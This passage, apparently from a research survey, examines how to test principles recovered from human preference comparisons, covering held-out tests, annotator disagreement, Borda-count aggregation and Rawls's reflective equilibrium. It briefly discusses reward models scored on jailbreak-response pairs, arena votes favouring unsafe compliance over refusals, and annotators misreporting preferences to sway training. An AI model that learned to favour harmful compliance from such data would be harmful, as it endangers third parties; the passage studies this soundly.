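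Testing the selected principles on separate pairs is less wasteful. A principle that did well by chance has no advantage on pairs that weren't used to select it, while one that reflects real preferences keeps most of its accuracy. Findeis and colleagues tested this way in their study of biases. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* did too, and this revealed the drop of almost nine points in the majority count's accuracy with the original principles.

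Some methods for writing rubrics filter them on the same pairs they came from, which makes the check part of the selection, not a held-out test. *OpenRubrics* (2025) keeps a rubric only if it leads the judge to the recorded choice on its source pair or pairs, and *CDRRM* applies a similar filter. A rubric that makes the judge choose at random has a 50% chance of passing on a single pair, and one that describes an accidental feature of the winning answer will nearly always pass. The pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how the rubrics would do on other pairs. Both methods use the surviving rubrics as training data, where some errors may be tolerable.

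Held-out pairs also become a less reliable test with repeated use. A researcher who tries 20 versions of a prompt and reports the one with the highest test accuracy has used the test pairs to choose the prompt, even if no principle came from them. The final version then has to be tested on another set of pairs that nobody has looked at.

### Baselines and a realistic ceiling

The judge without a constitution is the most important baseline, and it takes almost no effort to run. But it doesn't show how a bad constitution would affect the judge, which matters because any list of principles changes the prompt and may change the judge's behavior.

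A random constitution can serve as a baseline. When the algorithm skipped testing and filtering and picked candidate principles at random, GPT-4o scored 40.8% on the reversed AlpacaEval choices, 14 points better than with no constitution. Only the remaining 26 points of the improvement can therefore be credited to testing and selecting the principles. Irrelevant principles can be a tougher baseline on ordinary data. In Henneking and Beger's test on unaltered HH-RLHF pairs, principles about cats and dogs came within about four points of the recovered ones.

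For a stricter control, the researcher would assign the winner in each training pair at random, run the whole algorithm, and test the resulting constitution on the true held-out choices. A language model can find a reason for almost any choice, so a constitution extracted from random choices should look as plausible as the real one. Any accuracy above 50% must come from the judge or from general ideas about good answers. Repeating the procedure 20 times would show how high a constitution can score without information from the annotators.

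Comparing the constitution with a reward model tuned on the same pairs tests whether written principles are an efficient way to learn from them. Findeis and colleagues used a reward model with 400 million parameters and held back 10 of the 65 training pairs to decide when to stop tuning. On the reversed choices, tuning raised its accuracy only from 35.4% to 38.5%, though another table in the paper gives 46.6% for what seems to be the same test. With the larger training set, it reached 50.0%, well below the 61.5% of GPT-4o with a constitution. The comparison favours the constitution because GPT-4o is far more capable and the reward model had to unlearn its earlier training from very few examples. The researchers expect that a reward model trained on extensive data might do better than their method.

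The best possible score is usually well below 100%, because annotators disagree. Suppose that in half of a dataset's pairs, 95% of people prefer the same answer, while in the other half the split is 55% to 45%. Principles that always predicted the majority's choice would match one person's choice 95% of the time in the clear pairs and 55% in the contested ones, or 75% overall. Two randomly chosen people would agree with each other on only about 70% of the pairs. Agreement between annotators is a useful guide to the best possible score, but in this case it is somewhat lower.

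Recording the majority vote of four people, as in AlpacaEval, raises the ceiling in this example to about 78%. The ceiling is no higher because four people split evenly on 37% of the contested pairs, and no principle can predict the outcome of a random tie-break. A constitution with 68% accuracy is nearly two-thirds of the way from guessing (50%) to this ceiling, but only a little more than a third of the way to 100%.

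Unreliable judging lowers the measured accuracy too. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a model that voted again on the same principles and pairs favoured the same answer about 80% of the time. If random errors explain the changed votes, roughly 11% of the model's votes are wrong, and a principle that actually matches 70% of choices will appear to match about 66%.

### Changing what the test pairs have in common

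A held-out test is more demanding when the test pairs share less with the training pairs. The table orders the main options roughly by how much a good result would rule out.

| Test material | What a good result rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same source | Memorised details and lucky selection | Any correlate found throughout the source |
| New annotators | Habits peculiar to the original annotators | Correlates in the prompts and answers |
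| New prompts as well | Principles that only work for certain topics | The style of the models that wrote the answers |
| Answers from other models as well | Principles that merely recognise a particular model | Correlates found in most models' writing, such as length |
| Pairs built so that two principles disagree | The rival principle as a full explanation | A third principle that nobody considered |

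Datasets with planted principles fall outside this order because they test the method rather than any account of real people. Only they let a researcher compare the recovered principles with the true ones. But success on them may not carry over to human data. Henneking and Beger's improved algorithm did far worse on unaltered human choices than on choices generated from known principles.

Findeis and colleagues also extracted one set of constitutions from 100 helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and another from 100 harmlessness comparisons, then tested each set on 1,000 new pairs of both kinds. Over three runs, the constitutions beat the default judge on their own kind of data but transferred poorly to the other. The harmlessness constitutions all included principles against promoting illegal actions, which are of little use in judging helpfulness when, for example, both responses are recipes.

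Poor transfer doesn't always count against a principle. In the same researchers' bias study, "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58% of the choices it applied to in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena. It applied to about 3,500 pairs in PRISM and 520 in Chatbot Arena, so chance can't explain the difference. The participants may have had different tastes, or neutral answers may have had different faults in the two datasets. Testing on another dataset can reveal a principle's limits, but finding their cause takes further work.

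*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each user from that user's history, then tests it on new users and new subject matter together. After training on Amazon reviews, the model wrote rubrics for users who weren't in the training data, in a separate category of CDs and vinyl records. The two full versions of the method produced rubrics that represented each user well and discriminated well. A simpler version scored highly on the users' real data but discriminated poorly, because its rubrics were too permissive and generic. A rubric such as "writes clearly about the product" fits almost everyone, so a test needs examples that the rubric should reject. Because every new user got a new rubric, the experiment supports the *procedure* for writing rubrics but doesn't show that any fixed set of principles works for new users.

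### Testing named dimensions against random ones

The most careful recent test, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), uses films and moral dilemmas instead of chatbot answers. A language model first writes reasons for picking either side of many possible choices, without seeing what anyone chose. It then condenses these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas or emotional depth for the films. The method finds a direction for each dimension in an embedding of 4,096 numbers, then uses a person's choices to estimate ten weights that represent their preferences.

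The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 450 people for the dilemmas and 449 for the films. Each person made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the weights to 19 of these choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this until they had predicted all 20. They also chose the model's settings on one group of participants and scored it on another.

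The baseline replaces the ten named directions with ten random ones. Both versions learn only ten weights from 20 choices, which is much easier than learning 4,096. Among the roughly 150 participants in each study who gave no feedback beyond their choices, the named directions were more accurate than the random ones by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This gain must come from which directions the method uses. A random constitution serves the same purpose in a test of written principles.

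The results are more mixed against a harder baseline, the ten principal components. These are the directions along which the options vary most, and they have no readable names. The components predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, but predicted dilemma choices less well. For films, then, the names made the account easier to read but not more accurate.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested their models on pairs of options the participant hadn't yet seen, preferably pairs where the named and random dimensions led to opposite predictions and one model was confident. Participants rated the predictions from the named dimensions as more accurate in both studies. This test compares the models more directly than overall accuracy does, because overall accuracy includes many pairs where both models make the same prediction. But each person rated only one prediction from each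 model, on different pairs, and saw the prediction before judging it.

The other participants could correct the model's conclusions during the task, for example by removing a statement that they liked action films. For dilemmas, affirming or removing such statements raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points over the named dimensions alone. For films, it changed accuracy by −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants still clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste, so people's approval of a description can't replace a test of whether it predicts their choices.

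Disagreements and close calls can also improve principles before the final test. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) refines a shared bank of criteria on pairs near the decision boundary, where judges that write their own rubrics tend to fail. For each criterion, a judge decides whether each answer passes and which answer is better. The criterion scores +1 if only the first answer passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The judge's preference then adds 0.25 for the first answer or subtracts 0.25 for the second, so if both pass and the judge prefers the second, the criterion contributes −0.25.

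Such pairs would also make an informative test, provided they were not used for refinement. Accuracy will be lower on them than on ordinary pairs, so a researcher also needs a random sample to estimate how well the principles predict typical choices. In the citation example, the length rule is 10 points less accurate than the true rule over all pairs and 50 points less accurate on the pairs where the two disagree. Forty of those pairs would be enough to show which rule is better, since the true rule would predict about 30 correctly and the length rule about 10.

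### Changing the choices and retraining

Another way to test a recovered principle is to train a model on corrected data. If Chatbot Arena's votes contain a strong preference against refusals, correcting the votes where that preference is harmful should produce a safer model. Movva and colleagues used their anti-refusal feature to find harmful examples, relabelled them, and trained a reward model on the result. Its safety score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose by 37%, and overall performance didn't fall.

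This test changes the data and observes the effect, which accuracy on held-out choices can't show. It is good evidence that the feature identifies votes that affect training. But voters may have rejected refusals for other reasons, such as disliking short answers or lectures.

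## When the choices come from many people

A constitution can accurately predict held-out judgments without describing the preferences of any individual annotator. Most datasets pool the choices of hundreds or thousands of annotators, and people who want different things can together produce a pattern that none of them follows.

Suppose every pair in a dataset contrasts a concise answer with a detailed one. Of the annotators, 60% pick the concise answer 70% of the time, and the other 40% pick the detailed answer 90% of the time. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the detailed answer's share of all choices is

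0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54.

"Prefer the more detailed answer" matches 54% of the choices, and "prefer the more concise answer" matches 46%. Inverse constitutional AI would keep the first rule and discard the second, although most of the annotators usually want concise answers. Collecting new pairs from the same people, or from new annotators in the same population, would give the same result because the mixture of tastes would be the same.

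If a researcher knew which kind of answer each annotator liked and applied the corresponding rule, the rules would match 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 78% of the choices. Without that knowledge, the difference between 54% and 78% looks like random error.

The pooled result also depends on how many comparisons each group of annotators supplies. If those who like concise answers supplied more than two-thirds of the comparisons, the pool would favour concise answers, even though nobody's taste had changed. The minority's more consistent choices could justify the pooled result for detail if they show that the minority cares more. But people can also choose consistently because a difference is easy to see, even when it matters little to them.

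### What a single score does with disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, and so are the annotator's instructions if a developer merges data from several projects.

They prove that standard training on such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. If p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator picks answer a over answer b, then

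Borda count of a = the average of p(a, b) over all other answers b.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The result holds because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins is about equal to its actual number. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, the answers that win more often must end up with higher scores.

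A hypothetical chatbot that advises students on paying for university can give three answers: one covers only savings plans, one only grants, and one both. Richer students, who make up 60% of the users, like the savings answer best and the grants answer least. The other 40% like the combined answer best and the savings answer least. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against savings only | Against both | Against grants only | Average |
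|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Grants only | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The answer that covers both savings and grants gets the highest score, although 60% of users prefer the savings answer to each of the others. Many people would welcome this compromise, but it wins only because the comparisons include the grants answer, which it always beats. Without the grants answer, the savings answer would have won by 60% to 40%.

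The richer students can also change the outcome by lying. If they claim to prefer the grants answer to the compromise that includes both, the compromise wins only 40% of its comparisons on average, and the savings answer comes first with 60%. Economists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

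In one paper's example, a company whose customers are mostly high-income students asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Most say no, so training on their answers makes the company's chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose that reading about the grant leaves a high-income student worse off by 1 unit and a low-income student better off by 20. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, yet it loses 80% of the comparisons, because each comparison records only which option a student prefers and not how strongly.

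Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns one score per answer from comparisons alone will, in some cases, rank answers differently from their average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also prove that standard training ranks the answers correctly if each answer's departures from its average benefit are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. Careless slips may meet these conditions, but a lasting disagreement between two groups doesn't, because it affects some answers much more than others.

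Average benefit isn't always the better standard either, because it gives great weight to people with extreme preferences. The researchers acknowledge that catering to them could be dangerous. The Borda count limits their influence.

### Learning a spread of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to give each answer a distribution of scores. One version of their method, distributional preference learning, describes the distribution by a mean μ and a spread σ, and sets

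P(a chosen over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a's mean is 1 higher than b's and both spreads are 0.5, a wins 92% of the time. If a's spread is 3, it wins only 63% of the time. An answer that does only slightly better against weak rivals than against strong ones will therefore get a wide spread. A second version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed scores.

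The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF without telling the models whether a pair came from the helpfulness half or the harmlessness half. To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers' means rather than from the spread around each mean. For the version with a mean and a spread, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. It fell to 53% on the two combined, which shows that the method detected the conflict between them without labels.

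They then used pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The cautious variants in the table rate an answer using the score that only 1% of its distribution falls below, instead of the mean.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
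|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution alone made the models slightly worse at rejecting harmful responses. The improvement came from scoring responses cautiously, by the low end of their distributions. A harmful response to a jailbreak tends to be helpful in one sense and bad in another, so its distribution is wide and its low end is very low. The cautious models were about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model.

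A wide distribution shows that an answer is contentious, but not who disagrees about it. In the example with concise and detailed answers, the distribution could come from two groups with firm, opposing tastes or from a single group of people who waver. Anyone recovering principles has to distinguish these cases, because the first calls for two constitutions and the second for one weak principle.

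### Votes on principles and votes on answers

People can also agree completely on a rule and still produce pooled data that seem to contradict it. Suppose three annotators compare answers A and B. Each follows the rule "pick A if it is both accurate and safe, and otherwise pick B". They differ only in how they assess A.

| | Is A accurate? | Is A safe? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | No | B |
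| Annotator 2 | No | Yes | B |
| Annotator 3 | Yes | Yes | A |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | B |

Most annotators find A accurate and most find it safe, but most pick B. A researcher who recorded only the majority results in the bottom row would conclude that the annotators don't follow the rule, even though all three do.

This is the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with a court of three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Two judges find that there was a contract and two find that there was a breach, but only one finds both. The defendant is therefore not liable if the court votes on the verdict directly, but liable if it votes on each issue and derives the verdict from the results. With three conditions, each can have majority support even when every member of the group rejects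 the conclusion.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that meets some mild conditions can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into a consistent set for the group. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes overrule its majority on the conclusion or on one of the reasons for it.

This conflict need not be rare. If each of three annotators has a 70% chance of finding A accurate and, independently, a 70% chance of finding it safe, the majorities conflict in this way in about 13% of pairs. Adding annotators doesn't solve the problem, because in a very large crowd 70% would find A accurate and 70% would find it safe, but only 49% would find it both.

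A majority count over the principles in a recovered constitution can therefore disagree with the majority of annotators, even when each principle reflects what most of them think. To predict which answer people will pick, a researcher should use their votes on whole answers. To combine what annotators know about accuracy and safety, there is a good case for using their separate votes on each. To find out which rule people follow, a researcher should compare each annotator's choice with their own assessments, which requires a dataset that records both.

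### Features that win in one dataset and lose in another

Developers often mix several preference datasets to train one model. Movva and colleagues compared how the same features affect the win rate in five such datasets. Some effects were consistent. Direct answers with specific details tend to win, as do answers with headings and lists.

Many other effects change direction between datasets. Features that raise an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena often lower it in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. A flippant joke, for example, helps on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurts in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly prefer an informal tone, while PRISM's participants dislike it, and their dislike is the largest effect in the comparison. Answers that take a critical stance and stress harmful consequences do well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

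The sharpest conflict is over safety. In HH-RLHF, answers that go along with violent or illegal requests lose 14 points, and on Chatbot Arena, answers that refuse a request lose 31 points. Much of this difference may come from the instructions, since nobody asks Chatbot Arena's visitors to consider harm.

The other conflicts are also hard to attribute to different kinds of people. Reddit's data are comments people wrote for one another, and its "annotators" are readers who upvote what they enjoy. The same person might upvote a joke there and dislike it in a chatbot's reply to a question about religion. Whatever the cause, anyone who extracts one constitution from these datasets combined may find that jokes have no effect, because the gains in one dataset cancel the losses in another.

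### How much annotators differ within one dataset

Comparing annotators who had the same instructions and the same source of answers removes some of these complications. Community Alignment identifies its annotators by number, and many of them judged enough conversations to be analysed individually. For each feature j, Movva and colleagues refit their regression with a separate slope β_ja for each annotator a, which measures how much that annotator likes the feature. They assume that the slopes follow a bell curve with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. They then combine the separately estimated slopes, allowing for the error in each, so that τ_j reflects real differences between people and not just noise.

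The most divisive feature by far is writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Its average slope is −0.37, so annotators generally prefer lists, but the standard deviation across annotators is 0.42. A bell curve with these values extends well above zero, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. The same calculation gives rough estimates for other features.

| Feature | Average slope | Standard deviation | Annotators with the opposite preference |
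|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Plain prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

A principle in favour of practical suggestions would suit nearly everyone, but one in favour of lists would be wrong for almost one annotator in five. These percentages depend on the assumed bell curve, as the researchers did not count the annotators who prefer paragraphs. If people form two separate groups, the true share could differ. The ranking of features by how much they divide people seems more reliable. When the researchers split the annotators into two halves and repeated the analysis, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

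Some of the differences are linked to demographics and politics. The preference for paragraphs or lists varies with age, gender and education, and the reaction to cultural or spiritual reflections varies with political views. The published results show that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but in a dataset this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the results don't justify guessing what a particular person wants from their age.

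Using the person's own choices works better. The researchers fitted a general model to the choices of less active annotators, then used between 1 and 16 conversations from each more active annotator to adjust only the slope for paragraphs and lists. On that annotator's remaining conversations, which were held out, the area under the curve (the measure of prediction used earlier) rose by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, as expected from adjusting one feature out of 32. With few conversations, it was larger when the researchers picked those in which the answers differed most in format.

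### Constitutions for two groups and two users

Findeis and colleagues wrote separate constitutions for two groups in PRISM. Earlier analysis had found that participants born in one region (Group A) ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and participants born in another (Group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. To try to explain these rankings, the researchers collected 30 pairs in which Group A chose Mistral-7b over another model and 80 pairs in which Group B rejected Llama-2-7b. The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy over six runs.

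| Choices | Own group's constitution | No constitution | Other group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 61.5% | 57.1% | 37.9% |

Group A's constitutions tend to favour concise answers, while Group B's often favour more detailed descriptions. The researchers offer these constitutions as possible explanations of the groups' tastes.

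The way the pairs were chosen makes this difficult to accept. Mistral-7b wins all of Group A's pairs because the researchers left out those it lost. If Mistral-7b usually gives shorter answers than its rivals, a rule favouring short answers will fit the 30 pairs well, whether or not Group A likes short answers. The constitution may only describe how Mistral-7b writes. Extracting constitutions from pairs in which *other* participants chose Mistral-7b would be a useful control. If those constitutions also favoured short answers, that preference wouldn't be what sets Group A apart.

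The researchers also tested each constitution on the same pairs they extracted it from, because they had too few to set any aside. They consider this acceptable for explaining data, as opposed to predicting new choices. But for Group B, the constitution beats the default judge by only three or four pairs out of 80, and an algorithm that selects the best-fitting principles could easily gain that much by luck.

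Their personal constitutions rest on even less evidence. They picked two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, one with 12 recorded choices and one with 9, and extracted three principles for each, again without holding out any choices for testing. The first user's constitution raised GPT-4o's accuracy on that user's choices from 83% to 93%, and the second user's raised it from 89% to 94%. GPT-4o already got 10 of 12 and 8 of 9 right without the constitutions, so the average gain was about one choice for the first user and half a choice for the second.

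The prompt for this experiment also included an instruction to write principles specific to the samples shown, in the form "select x over y if z". Three such principles can merely restate a few of the choices. The experiment shows that the algorithm can write a readable constitution for one person, but it gives almost no evidence that the constitution would predict that person's next choice. Testing that would require many users, with some of each user's choices held back.

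### When a single chooser has several orderings

Even if we separate the choices by person, we may not find one consistent rule for each person. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied repeated choices by seven language models, so their evidence applies to people only by analogy. They had each model compare every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, characters in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, US cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life). They varied the wording of the question and the order of the items.

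In any model that adds independent random errors of the same kind to a single set of scores, if option i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then i must beat k at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The language models broke this condition more often than chance would allow in nearly all cases. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

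To explain such cycles, Chawla and colleagues assume that a model draws one of several orderings at random each time it chooses. Ordering k has probability π_k and its own scores θ_k, and some choices are pure coin flips, with probability α_k:

P(i chosen over j under ordering k) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · sigmoid(θ_ik − θ_jk).

This mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was 2.6 for human choices pooled from an existing survey of the same dilemmas.

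Separate orderings do not always represent separate sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed an effective 4.9 orderings to compare the populations of cities, a factual question with only one correct ordering, so some of the orderings must reflect patchy knowledge or inconsistent guessing. In the researchers' own tests on artificial data, the method also became less reliable with five orderings.

A mixture of this kind can be fitted without a record of who made each choice, so it could in principle find groups in anonymous data. But it requires many comparisons among the same few items, which chatbot datasets rarely provide because almost every pair of answers is new.

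### One constitution or many

A single constitution can draw on all the data, and everyone can read and criticise the same list. It works well for principles that nearly all annotators share, but on divisive ones it imposes the taste of whichever side made more choices or chose more consistently, as in the example with concise and detailed answers.

Constitutions for demographic groups may combine the disadvantages of both approaches. Suppose 60% of people in one region prefer concise answers, compared with 40% in another. A separate rule for each region would suit 60% of its people, only ten percentage points more than choosing a rule at random. Because of where they live, the other 40% would get answers that suit their neighbours instead of them.

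Small samples make this worse. If an algorithm tests hundreds of principles on only 30 pairs, several will fit by luck, and someone who already believes that people from a certain region are, say, deferential to authority may well find one that seems to confirm it. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations may fit a group's choices and that malicious actors could pick one to support discriminatory claims. A well-meaning researcher could do the same by mistake. Any claim about a group should at least hold for new members of the group and fail for people outside it.

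Personal constitutions avoid judging people by their group, but few people make enough choices to support one. The method that Movva and colleagues use for adjusting slopes suggests a solution. It starts everyone at the average and moves each person away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Roughly,

personal slope = w × (estimate from the person's own choices) + (1 − w) × (average slope), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

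and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose someone's choices suggest a slope of +0.60 for paragraphs, where the average is −0.37 and τ is 0.42. If s is 1.0, w is 0.15 and the personal slope is −0.22, so the system still gives this person lists. With more choices, s might fall to 0.42. Then w is 0.5, the slope is +0.12, and the system switches to paragraphs. For a feature on which people barely differ, with a τ of 0.07, the same s would give a w of about 0.03, and the person's apparent deviation would hardly count.

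A constitution could work the same way, with one list of principles for everyone and exceptions for individuals whose choices clearly call for them. Developers would still have to decide which principles allow exceptions. Movva and colleagues adjust only the format of answers, because personalising political content could leave users in echo chambers.

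## From what people chose to what they value

A developer who recovers a rule from a dataset may want to put it in a constitution and train a model on it. That assumes the rule predicts the annotators' choices, that it guided those choices, and that a model ought to follow it. Checking the rule against held-out judgments tests only whether it predicts choices. Rewriting answers to change a property such as length can show whether that property influenced people. Neither test shows that a model ought to follow the rule, since people can choose consistently for reasons they would be ashamed of. A rule can also be worth following even if it didn't guide anyone's choices. For example, annotators who can't tell a true answer from a confident false one may not choose true answers more often, although nearly all of them would want a model to be truthful.

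The step from prediction to guidance usually relies on common sense. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. "Prefer the university that comes first in the alphabet" predicts this choice as well as "prefer small classes", but nobody would believe it was the reason. They borrow the term *inversion problem* for working back from a choice to what the person wanted, when habits, impulses, biases and circumstances also affect it. People do this for one another without noticing, but a standard reward model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

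### Overruling the votes against refusals

Inferring what a model *ought* to do is harder, as the votes against refusals on Chatbot Arena show. The 31-point loss for refusals is the largest effect on the site, and it means a refusal wins only about a third of the time against an equally long answer that complies. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that voters overwhelmingly preferred answers that often contained unsafe content to refusals that had correctly turned down toxic requests.

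The researchers relabelled the data by swapping the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%, the reward model scored 8.9% with the original votes, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing just 1,000 well-chosen votes raised its score to 46.2%, though it still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

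Movva and colleagues also recalculated the leaderboard with the reversed votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A model rated 112 points above another wins about 66% of the votes between them.

Researchers need some authority to replace a person's recorded preference with its opposite. Movva and colleagues call the votes "misaligned", which implies a standard that doesn't come from the votes. The benchmark can't supply that authority, because someone had to decide which of its answers count as safe. The higher score shows that the reward model's choices now match those decisions more often.

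One justification for reversing some votes is that answers can affect people who don't vote. Someone who asks how to harass a neighbour can judge whether the answer is useful, but the neighbour has no say. This argument is strong for votes that reward help with crimes. It is weaker for the preference for sexual roleplay, which Movva and colleagues also list as potentially unsafe, because those answers mainly affect the person who asked for them.

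The votes may also not reflect what visitors value. Some visitors probably type toxic requests to see which model will break its rules, then vote for the one that does. They might still want the chatbots they use at work, or that their children use, to refuse. If so, reversing their votes wouldn't go against their values, but we would have to ask them to find out.

Any justification applies only to particular votes, not to refusals in general. The researchers reversed the pairs where the feature was strongest. Pairs lower on the list probably include more refusals of harmless requests, which voters have good reason to dislike. A developer who recovered "prefer answers that don't refuse" and put the opposite into a constitution would get a model that turns away people with ordinary questions.

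### Rawls's procedure

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable way to decide between people's competing interests, and proposes to find principles by studying judgments about particular cases. These judgments are much like pairwise comparisons. The judge is given the facts of a case and the interests in conflict, and prefers one interest to the others without giving a reason.

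Rawls then looks for what he calls an explication of the judgments, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same cases to the same verdicts. The principles must be in ordinary language that an average person can grasp, and there should be as few as possible, since a separate principle for every case would achieve nothing. Findeis and colleagues define a constitution in a similar way, but they accept partial agreement, while Rawls wants the principles to match every judgment in their range.

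Rawls says that an explication isn't a theory of what caused the judgments. They might come from moral insight or from emotions with a social origin, and he considers the difference irrelevant to his method. He therefore goes from reproducing judgments to justifying principles without claiming that the principles guided anyone. He can do this because of which judges and judgments he chooses.

His competent judges need only normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world. They must also be willing to weigh reasons on both sides, aware of their own prejudices, and able to imagine the interests of everyone involved as if they were their own. He doesn't define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because the judges' agreement with a principle would then be no evidence for it.

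The judgments have to meet seven conditions. The table compares them with a typical vote on Chatbot Arena.

| Rawls's condition | A typical vote |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding either way | Meets it |
| The judge has nothing to gain personally | Often fails, because visitors judge answers to their own requests |
| The case involves a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar and fairly easy kind | Usually fails, because most requests concern only the person asking |
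| The judge has looked carefully into the facts and everyone concerned has had a hearing | Usually fails |
| The judge feels certain | Unclear, because visitors can declare a tie but can't say how sure they are |
| Competent judges decide similar cases in the same way at other times | Rarely tested, because almost every pair is new |
| The judge does not consciously apply ethical principles | Probably meets it |

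Other datasets come closer to meeting some of the conditions. Bai and colleagues discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences, which resembles the requirement that judgments be certain. AlpacaEval's four verdicts on each pair show which judgments are stable. Rawls would exclude a pair on which competent judges split evenly, whereas Findeis and colleagues pick the winner at random.

The last condition deserves more attention than it gets in research on preferences. Rawls includes it because judgments reached by applying a principle are not a fair test of that principle. The same problem arises when annotators follow detailed written guidelines. A constitution recovered from their choices may just repeat the guidelines, in which case its high accuracy would be weak evidence of what the annotators value.

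These conditions would be far too strict if applied to every comparison. Rawls designed them for questions of justice between people. When a choice is a matter of taste, such as whether an answer should use a numbered list, the voter's personal interest in the answer qualifies them to judge it without an inquiry. The conditions matter when the answer could harm someone else or when the voter can't easily check the facts. Toxic answers could harm others, and the votes for them fail the condition that everyone concerned should have a hearing. That failure is a better reason to discount those votes than the researchers' dislike of the outcome.

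Even principles that fit considered judgments perfectly must pass further tests. Competent judges must be able to accept them freely after open discussion, and the principles should help to resolve cases on which people currently disagree. People should also sometimes keep a principle and give up a judgment that it contradicts. For example, Rawls notes that people often blame someone for a trait the person could not have changed by choice. When shown the rule against this, they often decide that the rule is right and their judgment was wrong. Rawls adds that it is desirable, though not essential, to find a mistaken belief or a bias that explains the original judgment.

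This test lets the person who made a recorded choice overrule it. If visitors to Chatbot Arena withdrew their votes for toxic answers after seeing them beside a principle against helping people to harm others, researchers could relabel those votes on the voters' authority. Movva and colleagues relabelled the data without this step, so they relied on their own judgment of what is safe.

### Revising judgments as well as principles

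Rawls later developed this idea into reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. One starts with considered judgments, made by people with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. One then looks for principles that fit those judgments, and may revise either the judgments or the principles where they conflict, until they agree.

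In narrow reflective equilibrium, the principles have to fit a person's initial judgments, with only minor corrections to those judgments. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the resulting principles to a grammar, which describes how a person speaks without showing that they ought to speak that way. Inverse constitutional AI is similar, except that the judgments it starts from needn't be carefully considered and it never corrects them.

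The wide version also brings in rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from other fields. Any judgment can change as a result. For example, if Community Alignment's annotators learned how often the environmental answers were irrelevant, they might reject a rule against environmental advice and accept one against irrelevant answers.

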